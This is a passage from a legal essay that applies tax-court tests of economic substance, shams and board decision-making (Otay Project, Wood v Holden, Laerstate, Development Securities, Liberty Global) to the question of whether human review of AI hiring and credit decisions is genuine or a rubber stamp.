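In *Otay Project LP v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (February 2026), the U.S. Tax Court examined both the purpose and the effect of a much more complicated deal. Al and Jim Baldwin were developing Otay Ranch, a large tract of land near San Diego, through a partnership. They fell out, and in 2005 an arbitrator ordered them to divide the land and dissolve their joint companies. He tossed a coin, which decided that Jim would divide the lots into two groups and Al would have first choice.

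The partnership faced a large tax bill. It had sold building lots to the brothers' separate homebuilding companies for promissory notes. Its accounting method let it postpone reporting the profit until it had built the roads and utilities it had promised. By 2012, about $714 million of that profit was still untaxed.

The brothers hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young, whose plan worked roughly as follows:

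1. The partnership moved the notes, and so the right to collect the money, into two new finance companies. One of these went to Al's side of the family and the other to Jim's. The duty to build stayed in the partnership, along with the untaxed profit.
2. In 2007, the brothers transferred at least half of the interests at the top of the ownership chain to family trusts and companies. Under the law at the time, a change that large ended the partnership for tax purposes and started a new one.
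3. The new partnership then adjusted its basis, which is the amount that the tax system treats as already invested in an asset and does not tax again. It claimed an increase of about $867 million.
4. When the partnership closed in 2012, it reported about $716 million of income and a deduction of about $744 million from the adjustment, which cancelled the income.

The court upheld the tax authority's refusal of $713,759,615 of the deduction, mainly on the ground that the partnership had miscalculated the adjustment. Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Applies the Economic Substance Doctrine to a Section 743(b) Adjustment* calls that reasoning controversial and reports that it prompted a motion for reconsideration. The court's alternative ground was that the transactions lacked economic substance. Because they predated section 7701(o), the court used the Ninth Circuit's version of the test, but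 it considered both matters that the statute covers.

**Did the brothers' economic position change?** The court found that the cash had gone in a circle. One of Jim's companies lent about $21 million to his homebuilding business, which used it to pay off notes to the partnership. The partnership then lent about $21 million back to the first company. Al's companies did the same with about $53 million. Afterwards, the brothers were still entitled to the payments and still jointly responsible for the construction. A new general partner took over the partnership, but each brother owned half of that too.

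The partnership replied that the plan had divided a real risk. Each brother had previously borne half the loss if the other's homebuilding companies failed to pay, and the finance companies changed that. The government's expert, finance professor Christopher James, thought the change was marginal, partly because the brothers had personally guaranteed the notes. The court accepted his analysis and found that the plan had no meaningful effect apart from tax.

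**Did they have another purpose?** The court accepted that the brothers had a reason to separate, but not that the finance companies served that purpose. The arbitrator had ordered a division of the property, whereas the plan divided the notes and left the brothers tied together by the construction work and the public bond obligations. The court concluded from Ernst & Young's opinions that the advisers had designed the transactions mainly to postpone tax indefinitely.

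So a genuine reason for the whole project did not justify steps that the project did not need. Courts can reach this conclusion in different ways. The U.S. Tax Court has sometimes examined the step that produced the tax benefit on its own, so that a taxpayer cannot use a genuine business to protect an artificial step. In this case it chose to judge the transactions as a whole, but its reasoning still focused on the finance companies and the new general partner.

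The result would probably have been the same under section 7701(o), because the transactions failed on both effect and purpose. The court was less clear about how small an effect it could ignore. The Ninth Circuit's wording refers to "any practical economic effects" beyond tax losses, and the plan had at least a few. But when the court considered the change of general partner, it called any benefit apart from tax "irrelevant in comparison to the tax benefits". This compares the benefits by size, and few side effects would look large next to a $714 million deduction.

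### The narrower English definition

English courts use "sham" to mean something closer to a pretence. The usual definition comes from *Snook v London and West Riding Investments Ltd*, a 1967 Court of Appeal case about a car on hire purchase. Lord Justice Diplock, as quoted in a later judgment on BAILII, held that all the parties "must have a common intention" that their documents will not create the rights and obligations they appear to create. In a case about a declaration of trust, reported by Estates Gazette, the court added that the parties must intend to give a false impression to outsiders or the court.

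Under this definition, Gregory's reorganisation was not a sham. Everyone involved wanted Averill to exist, to own the Monitor shares and to hand them over when it dissolved, and all of that happened. The Baldwins' finance companies would probably not be shams either, for the same reason. Knetsch is a closer case because the trial judge found that neither Knetsch nor the insurer intended him to be in debt.

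A bad motive does not make a transaction a sham if there is no pretence. In one case reported in Estates Gazette, the occupier of a home claimed the Rent Acts' protection for tenants. Companies, not the occupier, had taken the tenancies, an arrangement meant to keep the Acts from applying. The court rejected the claim because the companies were genuine tenants, so the lettings were not shams.

The requirement of a shared intention is hard to apply when one person plans the arrangement and another only signs. In *Unilateral intention and dishonesty in sham trusts*, Graham and Wells (2026) discuss whether a trust can be a sham if the person who set it up meant to deceive but the trustees did not. Similarly, an employer that sincerely believed the recruiter was reading all 400 applications could argue that they had no shared intention to mislead anyone, even if she read none.

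English judges can still refuse a tax benefit without finding a sham, by interpreting the statute according to its purpose, much as Hand did. But anyone who relies on *Snook* has to prove what several people privately intended, whereas the government won its case against Knetsch by adding up what he had paid and received.

Each element of these tests has a possible counterpart in the review of AI decisions:

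| Tax element | Question in a tax case | Possible question about human review |
|---|---|---|
| Intention of the statute (*Gregory*) | Was this the kind of reorganisation that Congress meant? | Was this the kind of review that the law meant? |
| Sham in fact (*Goodstein*) | Did anyone lend the money? | Did anyone review the case? |
| Sham in substance (*Knetsch*) | Did the deal change anything except tax? | Could the review change anything except the organisation's legal position? |
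| Real risk (*Frank Lyon*) | Who had to pay if the deal went wrong? | What happened when the reviewer disagreed? |
| Economic substance, part (A) | Did the taxpayer's position change in a meaningful way? | Did the review give the decision a real chance of changing? |
| Business purpose, part (B) | Did the taxpayer have a substantial reason other than tax? | Did the organisation have a substantial reason for the review other than compliance? |
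| Shared intention (*Snook*) | Did all the parties mean to mislead? | Did the organisation and the reviewer both know that the sign-off was for show? |

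## How do tax courts decide whether a board decided or only signed?

In each of the tax cases closest to the recruiter's situation, company directors had signed the documents, but the tax authority argued that someone else had already made the decision.

The answer affects tax because the UK and Australia can treat a foreign company as resident if its central management and control is in their country, meaning that people actually make its most important decisions there. The Court of Appeal's *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020) traces the test to a 1906 case about the diamond company De Beers, which had its head office, shareholder meetings and mines in South Africa. Directors meeting in London controlled nearly everything except the mining, including the diamond contracts and the use of profits, so the company was resident in the UK. The House of Lords reasoned that otherwise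 a company run from England could avoid tax by registering abroad.

Corporate groups therefore have a reason to give a foreign subsidiary a local board. In *Unit Construction v Bullock*, a later House of Lords case, the boards of three Kenyan companies had "stood aside" while their parent's board in London ran the companies. The companies' rules placed management in Kenya, but the court looked at where they were actually managed and found that they were UK resident. By the same reasoning, an employer's policy that recruiters make all hiring decisions does not show that recruiters actually make them.

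It is harder to decide a case in which the local board did meet and did sign.

### Following advice is still deciding

Ron and Gail Wood wanted to sell their chain of greetings card shops, and the accountants Price Waterhouse designed a series of transfers to avoid a large capital gains tax bill. The plan needed a company outside the UK, so a company owned by the family's offshore trusts bought a dormant Dutch company, Eulalia. A trust company owned by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO became Eulalia's sole managing director. In July 1996, Eulalia bought almost half of the shares in the business for £23.7 million, using an interest-free loan from the seller, and in October it sold them for about £30.8 million. The tax authority treated Eulalia as UK resident and assessed the Woods for about £12.3 million.

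Price Waterhouse drafted the July agreement and sent out the final version on 23 July. Two ABN AMRO representatives signed it the next day. The evidence from ABN AMRO's files contained nothing about the basis for the price or any advice on it. The special commissioners, who heard tax appeals at the time, decided against the Woods. They held that a signature was not enough and that an "effective decision" required "some minimum level of information".

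A High Court judge reversed that ruling, and the Court of Appeal agreed in *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually known as *Wood v Holden*. The Court of Appeal distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises or influences from one who dictates. Price Waterhouse expected ABN AMRO to sign, but there was no evidence that anyone had told ABN AMRO what to decide, and it could have refused. A decision counted even if it was poorly informed. The High Court judge had allowed one exception, for directors who sign "mindlessly" without even thinking what the documents are.

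The reasoning is weakest where the Court of Appeal infers from the signatures that ABN AMRO must have decided to sign. That inference is fair for a multimillion-pound purchase by part of a major bank with a reputation to protect, but applying it to the recruiter's 311th click of the day would assume that the recruiter made a decision, which is the point in dispute.

The way the courts applied the burden of proof also helped the Woods. They had to show that the tax assessment was wrong, and they produced the documents, called two Price Waterhouse partners as witnesses and supplied a statement from ABN AMRO's trust company. The courts then expected the tax authority to offer some evidence that a person in the UK had made the decision, but it could point only to the existence of the tax plan. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it produced too little evidence about its own reviewers.

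### The least a director must know

The First-tier Tribunal reached the opposite conclusion in *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009). Dieter Bock, a German investor, owned Laerstate, a Dutch company with a large stake in the British conglomerate Lonrho, and was also Lonrho's joint chief executive. Laerstate's other director, Johannes Trapman, lived in the Netherlands. In August 1996, Bock resigned from Laerstate's board, leaving Trapman as the only person who could sign for it. Two months later, Trapman signed a notice requiring the mining company Anglo American to buy Laerstate's shares for about £258 million.

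The tribunal concluded from the timing that Trapman had not been free to decide, although both men said he had. Before Laerstate could require the purchase, it had to announce its intention to sell, which it did on 24 September. Two days later, Bock wrote to Anglo American about a phone call in which he had said that he would give formal notice to sell "my shares". The tribunal concluded that he must have known the notice was about to go out. Trapman could have required the purchase from 9 October, when Bock was still negotiating, but he waited another 20 days. This delayed the payment of £258 million, and neither man explained why he waited.

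Bock was entitled to influence Trapman. The tribunal said it would have accepted that Trapman made the September decision if the two men had given a more modest account, in which they had a full discussion, Bock explained what he wanted, and Trapman considered the alternatives before agreeing.

The First-tier Tribunal also described a scale from blind signing to informed decision, which is easy to adapt to the recruiter:

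| What the director does | Is it a decision? | What a recruiter might do |
|---|---|---|
| Signs at an open signature page, whatever the document is | No | Approves the whole queue without opening an application |
| Knows what the document is, but signs without considering whether to and lacks the "absolute minimum" of information needed to choose | No | Knows that she is rejecting a nurse, but sees only the score |
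| Considers whether to sign, with that minimum but less than a reasonable director would want | Yes, though an ill-informed one | Skims the CV and accepts the score |
| Has enough information for an informed decision | Yes | Reads the application and understands what the score measures |

The tribunal's example of the minimum for a share sale is some knowledge or advice about whether the price is sensible. This is hard to reconcile with *Wood v Holden*, where the higher court rejected the commissioners' requirement for a minimum level of information. The tribunal suggested that the higher court had in mind directors on the third row of the table. But it also offered the unexplained £23.7 million price as a possible example of too little information, which comes close to saying that ABN AMRO should have failed the test. A first-level tribunal cannot overrule the Court of Appeal, so *Laerstate*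 does not settle how much a director must know.

### Meetings held for show

In the High Court of Australia case *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), Vanda Gould, who lived in Sydney, had deliberately concealed his control of four foreign companies that made profits on Australian shares. Peter Borgas, based in the Swiss town of Neuchâtel, was a director of three of them. He testified that he made the commercial decisions, but the trial judge found this untruthful and the supporting documents contrived, and concluded that nothing had happened in Neuchâtel "but the generation of pieces of paper".

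The fourth company, Hua Wang Bank in Samoa, took deposits from Gould and his clients and lent the money to related companies. Its directors came from a local firm that supplied directors. They knew nothing about the depositors or borrowers and documented whatever Gould told them to.

The companies argued that none of this mattered as long as the lawful directors had formally approved each step. They said that if residence depended on what directors were thinking, nobody could be sure where a company owed tax, and there would be far more litigation. Employers could raise the same objection to any rule that depends on whether a reviewer really considered a case, and they would be right that a signature is easier to verify.

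The judges unanimously rejected the companies' appeals. The High Court of Australia's (2016) summary of the case describes boards that met only to "mechanically implement or rubber-stamp" Gould's decisions. Four of the judges compared this with *Unit Construction*, in a passage that the English Court of Appeal later quoted. They asked why it should matter whether an outsider makes a board's decisions without any meetings or the directors meet only to act out "the pretence of making those decisions". They added that courts should not follow *Wood v Holden* if it means that directors can just carry out directions. Directors may adopt a parent company's recommendation, but they must consider whether it serves their own company's interests.

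Hua Wang Bank made a subtler argument. It said its business was so simple that every loan was plainly in its interest and its directors could do their job without explicit thought. This failed too, but a similar argument is more persuasive in easy hiring cases. If an applicant for a nursing post has no licence, the recruiter has little to think about. She still has to see that the licence is missing, whereas the Samoan directors knew nothing about the companies they were lending to.

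### Checking that it is legal, but not whether it is wise

*Development Securities* is the most difficult of these cases, because the directors were honest and did some real work. In 2004, a UK property group owned companies and buildings that were worth less than it had paid for them. UK law let a seller adjust an asset's cost for inflation to reduce a taxable gain, but not to enlarge a loss. The accountants PwC devised a plan for three new Jersey subsidiaries to buy the assets with the parent's money, at original cost plus inflation, and then become UK resident so that the group could claim larger losses. PwC's paper valued one property at about £7 million and proposed a price of about £20.1 million. The group hoped to save around £8 million in tax.

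Both sides accepted that the plan worked if the subsidiaries were resident in Jersey when they exercised their options to buy. Three of the four directors were Jersey professionals. The board met four times in about a month, and the first meeting lasted from 11 am to 4 pm with a break for lunch. The directors asked about stamp duty, noticed a discrepancy in a notice period and took legal advice in the UK and Jersey. But the first tribunal found that they had never discussed whether the purchases were a good idea for the subsidiaries or the group.

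The result changed at each level:

1. In 2017, the First-tier Tribunal ruled for the tax authority. The directors knew what they were signing, but they had acted on what they saw as the parent's instruction and had checked only that it was lawful.
2. In 2019, the Upper Tribunal ruled for the group. It held that the directors had understood the scheme, considered it and fulfilled their duties, and that the first tribunal had mistaken a shareholder's approval for an order.
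3. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled for the tax authority. It held that the Upper Tribunal had misread the original decision, which concerned what the directors did and had not accused them of breaching any duty.

The three appeal judges agreed on the result but not on the reasoning behind the original ruling. Lord Justice Nugee had "very considerable reservations" about that reasoning. He thought the only question was whether the directors had made the decision, however little thought they gave it, and that the parent's instruction explained why they decided to buy but did not show that they hadn't decided. Lord Justice David Richards, by contrast, thought that if the directors were acting on an instruction, it inevitably followed that the parent had made the decision. Lord Justice Newey, who gave the main judgment, took no position on Nugee's reservations.

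The group had also offered no other ground for upholding its win, so the court had to consider only whether the Upper Tribunal's reasons were sound. The case therefore gives less support than its result suggests to a general rule that a board must consider the merits.

The stricter view makes more sense for human review. Nugee's approach may be enough to decide where a company is resident, but an applicant needs someone to consider whether the rejection is right. A recruiter who checks that the score belongs to the right person and that the system ran normally has done roughly what the Jersey directors did. The same is true of the reviewer in Colorado's draft example who confirms that a shopper's credit score was below the threshold.

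The later case *Haworth v HMRC* concerned a related test in tax treaties, the "place of effective management", which decides between two countries that both claim a taxpayer as resident. The taxpayers argued that *Wood v Holden* also determined where trusts were effectively managed. They lost in the Upper Tribunal, and the Court of Appeal dismissed their appeal in 2025. A court can therefore find that the real management lay with whoever was running the wider plan, even if the trustees made the decision themselves.

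### The evidence that persuaded judges

The courts gave formal minutes little weight in these cases. The Jersey minutes recorded that the board had acted "after consideration", and the first tribunal dismissed this as formulaic. Evidence that had not been prepared for a court was more persuasive, and much of it has a counterpart in AI review.

| Evidence | In the tax cases | In an AI review |
|---|---|---|
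| Timing | Bock could tell Anglo American that notice was coming | Whether rejection emails were ready before the recruiter approved them |
| Authorship | Bock negotiated the deals and Trapman signed | Whether the recruiter or the system wrote the reasons |
| Informal notes | The Jersey note-taker wrote of an "instruction" from the parent | Managers' messages about how often to disagree |
| Knowledge | The Samoan directors knew nothing about the borrowers | What the recruiter had opened |
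| Missed errors | The Jersey board overlooked a false statement in the parent's resolution | Obvious mistakes in approved files |
| Changes of personnel | Laerstate ran in the same way after Bock left its board | Whether results change when a reviewer leaves |

Errors that someone did catch are harder to interpret. The Upper Tribunal thought the Jersey directors showed they were applying their minds when they found the discrepancy in the notice period. But Lord Justice David Richards pointed out that directors who are following an instruction also want the documents to be in order. Similarly, a recruiter who corrects a misspelt name has shown that she read the page, but not that she considered whether to reject the applicant.

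None of these cases required proof that a board had ever refused anything. In *Esquire Nominees*, an Australian case from the early 1970s, directors on Norfolk Island had carried out a tax scheme that accountants in Australia had planned in detail. The judge still found that the company was resident on Norfolk Island. He believed that the directors had followed the plan because they accepted that it was in the beneficiaries' interest, and that they would have declined to do anything improper or inadvisable. The *Laerstate* tribunal saw no need to ask what directors would have refused. A reviewer who has never overridden an AI system could therefore pass such a test, but she would need other evidence that she was free to disagree and had considered doing so.

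### The OECD rule on controlling a risk

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction more explicitly in its transfer pricing guidelines. Transfer prices are what companies in the same group charge each other, and they affect how much profit each country can tax. Under the guidelines, a company that claims the profit from bearing a risk must control that risk. It must be capable of deciding whether to take on the risk and how to respond to it, and it must actually make those decisions. The people deciding need relevant competence and information. If they meet only to approve a decision made elsewhere, their minutes and signatures do not establish control.

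Applied to AI review, a rule with both parts would stop an employer from relying on training certificates and override buttons alone.

The guidelines also allow a company to outsource the daily management of a risk if it sets the objectives, chooses the provider, assesses the results and can end the arrangement. An employer could control an AI system in much the same way, by setting its limits and auditing its results. That may be sensible oversight of the system, but it would not satisfy a law that requires a person to consider each applicant's case.

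### Where the comparison with AI review breaks down

A recruiter who agrees with almost every score may be deciding, as ABN AMRO did, or only signing, as Trapman did. The tax cases suggest asking whether she knew enough to disagree, whether she considered disagreeing, and whether anyone had told her what to decide.

The question about instructions needs some adjustment for AI. UK company law uses the term "shadow director" for someone outside the board whose instructions the directors usually follow, and Gould came close to being one. A scoring model has no stake in the result and doesn't instruct the recruiter. Any instruction is more likely to come from the employer, which chose the system and decided that one person should process 400 applications in a shift. If the recruiter's manager reprimands her whenever she departs from the score, the employer is dictating the result through the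 system. If nobody pressures her and she defers to the score out of automation bias, there is no one in the position of Gould or Bock.

In a tax case, the court tries to determine where a company is managed. In *Unit Construction*, Viscount Simonds objected that if he ignored what had really happened in London, the company would have no central management at all. One part of the inquiry is easier for a regulator applying a rule on solely automated decisions, because the regulator can accept that no person made the decision and needs to establish only that the recruiter didn't.

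The tax test also doesn't ensure that a decision is good, because courts use it only to find out who decided and where. The participants in the heart-sound experiment who sincerely considered each recording and still followed a failing AI would pass easily.

The biggest practical difference is the number of decisions. The first hearing in *Development Securities* took ten days, with oral evidence, to examine a few board meetings about one plan. At that rate, a tribunal would need 4,000 days to examine one of the recruiter's shifts. Witnesses wouldn't help much. The special commissioners in *Wood v Holden* found it entirely believable that a witness could not remember a multimillion-pound deal after seven years, and the recruiter may not remember a particular application after a week.

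The cases offer a partial solution, because the test has always looked at a company's "course of business and trading" as well as individual documents. The First-tier Tribunal rejected Laerstate's attempt to divide its history into separate board resolutions and signatures, each with its own location. A regulator could likewise examine how a recruiter works over several months without reconstructing every click. But a tax court has to reach only one answer about where a company is managed, whereas each applicant has a separate decision to challenge. Even if the recruiter reviews most applications properly, she may have approved the AI's decision on the disputed one without reviewing it.

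## Can purpose be tested when the law itself demands the review?

Business purpose is the hardest part of the tax test to apply to human review. A taxpayer needs a substantial non-tax reason for a transaction, so an organisation would need a substantial reason other than compliance for its reviews, and many honest organisations have none. Suppose an employer in Colorado hires a trained reviewer, gives her half an hour for each rejected applicant who asks for a review, and reinstates everyone she thinks the AI system misjudged, but does this only because state law requires it. The employer would fail the test even though its reviews are real.

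Some empty arrangements would also pass the purpose part of the test. A bank might pay people to click "approve" on AI lending decisions because customers like to hear that a human checks every loan. The bank then has a good commercial reason for the clicks, even though nobody reviews the decisions.

Tax law faces the same objection, because governments often use tax benefits to get people to do things that they would not otherwise do.

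### Investments that lose money before tax

In the late 1970s, Congress offered tax benefits to people who invested in alternative energy. Seymour Sacks bought 15 solar water heaters at $4,800 each and leased them back to the seller, which rented them to homeowners. The tax authority called the deal a sham, and the Tax Court agreed. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Sacks v. Commissioner* (Kleinfeld, 1995). The heaters were on people's roofs, and Sacks had paid the market price and was personally liable for the debt.

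Kleinfeld reasoned that if the tax authority could refuse the benefits to anyone who invested because of them, people would make only the investments they would have made anyway. He cited Learned Hand, the judge in Gregory's case, who had said that a wish to escape tax is "legally neutral" but an intention "merely to draught the papers" defeats the tax benefit.

Sacks could have made a profit before tax if energy prices had kept rising, but Cross Refined Coal had no chance of one. The company operated at a South Carolina power station, where it bought coal from the utility, treated it to burn more cleanly and sold it back for 75 cents a ton less than it had paid. It did this to earn a tax credit that Congress had created to encourage cleaner coal, and it claimed more than $25.8 million in credits for 2011 and 2012.

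In *Cross Refined Coal LLC et al. v. Commissioner*, the tax authority argued that the company's three members were not genuine partners, partly because the company could never make money without the tax credit. Judge Katsas (2022) rejected this argument for the D.C. Circuit. The company had produced the coal that Congress wanted, and its members had shared the running costs, including about $2.9 million during two long shutdowns when it earned no credits. Katsas contrasted the company with a partnership in an earlier case that had bought and sold debt only to create a tax loss.

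The principle is not completely secure. *Cross Refined Coal* was about what counts as a partnership, not about section 7701(o), the statutory test of economic substance. In 2019, another appeals court refused an alternative-fuel credit to a business that had never reasonably expected a profit apart from the credit. Still, *Sacks* and *Cross Refined Coal* both accept a tax benefit as a motive when the taxpayer supplies what the benefit was meant to encourage. An employer that reviews applications only because the law requires it has an even better excuse, because it had no choice, as long as its reviews are real.

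### Whether the tax test applies at all

The economic substance test in section 7701(o) applies only to transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant". Courts must decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section, so they must look to earlier cases, none of which used the word "relevant". Two courts have recently disagreed about how to do this.

The U.S. Tax Court's *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025) concerned Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon who set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and the insurers owed no tax on premium income below a yearly limit, initially $1.2 million. Over four years, the businesses paid the two insurers just over $4.5 million. Meanwhile, Patel kept buying ordinary insurance against many of the same risks for $68,000 to $106,000 a year.

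The Tax Court held that relevance is a separate first step, because the word "relevant" would otherwise add nothing to the statute. It then decided that question quickly, since courts had applied the doctrine to insurance before, including in a 1995 case about a company that owned its own insurer in Bermuda.

Patel and his wife argued that Congress had induced the arrangement by giving small insurers a tax break. The court answered that the break applied to an insurer's income, while the couple were claiming deductions for premiums. The court had also already found that what they bought was not insurance. The second point applies easily to human review, because a law that requires reviews gives nobody a reason to sign off without reviewing.

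In its *Amicus Brief Patel v Commissioner* (2024), the American College of Tax Counsel had argued more broadly that the doctrine is not relevant to tax incentives. The court did not have to decide this question, because the Patels had not done what the incentive was meant to encourage.

### The four steps of Project Soy

The Tenth Circuit addressed the relevance question more directly in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (April 2026). Liberty Global, a US telecommunications company, controlled a Belgian holding company that owned the operator Telenet. If it sold the holding company, it could treat its gain, up to the amount of the holding company's past earnings, as a dividend and deduct it. The US would normally have taxed those earnings already, but only if an American shareholder still owned the holding company on the last day of its tax year.

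Liberty Global's advisers saw that a sale a few days earlier would leave the earnings untaxed but still available to support the deduction. Their plan, Project Soy, had four steps:

1. Telenet reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which gave the holding company a claim against it for roughly that amount.
2. The holding company bought a financing company from Telenet for $4. For US tax purposes, Telenet's debts to the financing company now counted as debts to the holding company.
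3. Telenet replaced some of its ordinary shares with debt and preferred shares, and changed its legal form. US tax law had treated it as part of the holding company and now treated it as a separate company that had just acquired the holding company's business. This gave the holding company about $4.6 billion of earnings.
4. A Liberty Global subsidiary sold its stake in the holding company to Liberty Global's own British parent, at a gain of $2.4 billion. The earnings from the third step turned the whole gain into a deductible dividend.

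All this took four days in December 2018, and Liberty Global later sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. It conceded that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because each step complied with the tax code.

Liberty Global lost by two votes to one. The majority called the dispute about a separate first step "a red herring". In its view, the economic substance doctrine was relevant because Liberty Global had used the rules mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. The majority accepted that Congress can reward transactions with no economic substance, but found no sign that Congress had meant to reward this one. It also refused to exempt the project just because some of its steps were ordinary, such as reorganising a company, since advisers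 would then add an ordinary step to every scheme.

Judge Eid's dissent said this gave the government "a blank check". She would apply the doctrine only where the wording of a tax benefit makes it depend on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. Knetsch's deduction for interest, for example, depended on whether he really owed a debt. The date of a sale is different, because the law generally lets owners choose when to sell, even for tax reasons. Nobody disputed that the gain in the final step was real.

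Commentators disagreed too. The blog post *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (Federal Tax Procedure, 2026) agreed with the majority and called the steps "farcical". The law firm Davis Polk thought the ruling gave no meaningful guidance and was in tension with a recent Tax Court opinion. Liberty Global asked for a rehearing. Several business groups supported the request, arguing that the court should have made a separate finding on relevance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*.

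On 17 August 2026, the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court, which left the April ruling in place. Three of the 12 judges voted for a rehearing by the full court. Eid dissented again, this time citing *Patel*.

The majority and Eid would probably reach the same result for most rules on human review. The majority would consider what lawmakers wanted from the review, and Eid would consider whether the rule's wording depends on what really happened, as "meaningful human involvement" clearly does. They would disagree about a rule that required only a named employee's signature. Eid would probably accept the signature, while the majority could still ask whether lawmakers had meant something more.

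### The argument for borrowing the test

Section 7701(o) covers only income tax benefits, so it has no legal force over human review. Anyone who wants to use it there has to argue by analogy, roughly as follows:

1. The law gives an organisation an advantage if a person reviews its AI decisions.
2. An organisation can satisfy the words of the law with an approval that had no real chance of changing the decision.
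3. Lawmakers offered the advantage because they expected review to correct some wrong decisions.
4. A court or regulator may therefore disregard an approval that satisfies the words but defeats this aim.
5. Reviews defeat this aim if the organisation had no reason for them other than compliance.

The advantage is hardly in doubt, but it is hard to value in dollars. A court therefore could not easily weigh it against the review's other benefits, whereas the judge could make that kind of comparison with the Baldwin brothers' deduction.

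The wording of a law determines whether an empty approval satisfies it. In Colorado, a reviewer who defaults to the system's output has not carried out the review that a rejected applicant can request. A regulator needs no special doctrine to reject the employer's claim that a review took place, because the claim is false, like Goodstein's claim to have borrowed money. The tax cases would then help only with proof. They are more useful where a law restricts only decisions based "solely" on automation.

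The aim of a review is harder to establish than to assume. Lawmakers may also want a rejected applicant to be able to talk to a person, or an identifiable employee to answer for the result. A review that almost never changed a decision could still serve those aims. The *Liberty Global* majority had an easier task because the company did not argue that Congress had intended to allow its deduction.

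The power to disregard an approval probably has the weakest legal support. US tax courts can rely on ninety years of precedent and a statute, but a privacy or employment regulator can't. Eid's complaint that judges should not fix Congress's drafting errors would therefore be stronger in those fields. But European courts have reached similar results by interpretation, as the Amsterdam court did in Uber's case. Lawmakers can also write the standard into the statute, which is safer because organisations then know what they have to do.

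The final premise is false for the same reason that Sacks and Cross Refined Coal won their cases. Compliance is a good reason to carry out a real review. Hand had accepted a similar principle in tax law in the Second Circuit's opinion on Gregory's company. If Gregory had done what the statute intended, he wrote, it was "of no consequence" that she had done it to avoid tax.

So we can borrow the question about effect but have to change the one about purpose. It makes more sense to ask whether the organisation set up its reviews to do what lawmakers wanted.

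### How an organisation's purpose shows

An organisation's choices are usually better evidence of its purpose than its stated reasons are. In *Patel*, the court looked at how the parties had set the premiums. An insurer normally prices a policy by its risk, but Patel named the amounts he wanted to pay, and the actuary changed his figures on request.

Staffing is similar, because an employer that wants its reviewers to catch mistakes has to consider how long a disagreement takes. Suppose the recruiter needs 15 minutes to read an application properly, decide that the score is wrong and write down why. Then 32 disagreements would fill her eight-hour shift and leave no time for the other 368 applications. If the employer's own tests show that the system is wrong about one applicant in ten, she should disagree about 40 times a shift. An employer that knows this and keeps the target at 400 applications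 can't plausibly claim that it expects her to catch the errors.

The instructions reviewers receive also matter. A lender that wants to catch unfair refusals will tell its reviewers to consider the applicant's evidence. Telling them only to confirm that the system ran properly, as in Colorado's store-card example, might suit a rule about technical reliability, but not one that lets people contest a decision.

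A regulator should also find out what happens to reviewers who disagree with the system. A reprimand alone proves little, because an employer may reasonably correct a recruiter who keeps overriding accurate scores. Comparing how the employer treats the two kinds of mistake is more informative. If a recruiter is warned for wrongly overriding the system but not for wrongly approving its output, her safest course is to sign. The same is true if she must justify every disagreement but no agreement, as the Polish clerks had to. Asking for a sentence of reasons in both cases would remove that difference, but it would take time the recruiter doesn't have.

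Internal messages helped decide *Patel*. Patel's assistant wrote that he "wanted to know what the max is that we can pay into the captive", meaning his insurance company. His lawyer wrote a business plan for the insurer, but the court found that the lawyer wrote it to justify a decision Patel had already made. A review policy that an employer writes after an applicant complains deserves similar suspicion.

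Messages about compliance need more careful reading. An honest compliance officer would write, "We need a human in the process because of Article 22." "We just need a name on it, so don't let her slow things down" is much worse, because it shows that the writer knows the difference between a review and a signature. Even then, one manager's message may not reflect what the organisation does, and an organisation with cautious lawyers may leave no such messages. A regulator would want to see whether the staffing and the treatment of disagreements match what the organisation says about its reviews.

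Mixed motives should not count against anyone. According to *Patel*, courts in the Fifth Circuit allowed taxpayers to seek both tax benefits and profits before Congress wrote the doctrine into statute. An employer may likewise want both to avoid a fine and to hire better nurses.

Most of this evidence also helps to show whether a review could have changed the result, so examining purpose adds less here than in tax law. Purpose still helps to distinguish a badly designed review from one that the organisation never wanted to work.

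### Questions that officials need not answer

US law limits how far anyone can inquire into what a government reviewer was thinking. The limit comes from the *Morgan* cases, a series of Supreme Court rulings between 1936 and 1941 about the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture let livestock traders charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The traders alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence. In 1936, the Court held that this, if true, would make his order invalid, because "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence, but the person deciding had to consider it.

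This comes close to a modern definition of meaningful human review, with an AI system in place of the subordinates. But the later rulings made the requirement hard to enforce. In 1938, the Court said judges should not "probe the mental processes" of a Secretary who had given the hearing that the law required. By 1941, the traders' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Court said he should never have had to face such questioning, any more than a judge should.

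There are exceptions. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), about a highway through a Memphis park, the Court said that officials who had made no formal findings might have to explain themselves. If officials did make findings at the time, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning them. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The evidence showed that the Secretary of Commerce had settled on the question first and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it, much as Patel's business plan came after his decision.

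When a caseworker at a benefits office signs a refusal that includes a paragraph of reasons, that paragraph may be enough to stop a court from asking whether the caseworker read the file. This protection is sensible if the caseworker wrote the reasons, because they are evidence of thought, but it is much harder to defend if an AI system wrote them.

A claimant would do better to ask for access logs and staffing figures, which show what people did without anyone having to testify about their thoughts. The court might still refuse to look beyond the official record. These limits do not protect a private employer, so the *Morgan* cases would not stop Colorado's attorney general from questioning the recruiter or her manager.

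### A sincere reviewer whose employer wants only a signature

The recruiter and her employer may also have different purposes. Suppose her manager has told colleagues that the company only needs her name on the file, but nobody has told her. On a quiet day she gets 40 applications, reads each one for 12 minutes and overturns three rejections. Nobody is paying attention, so all three applicants get interviews.

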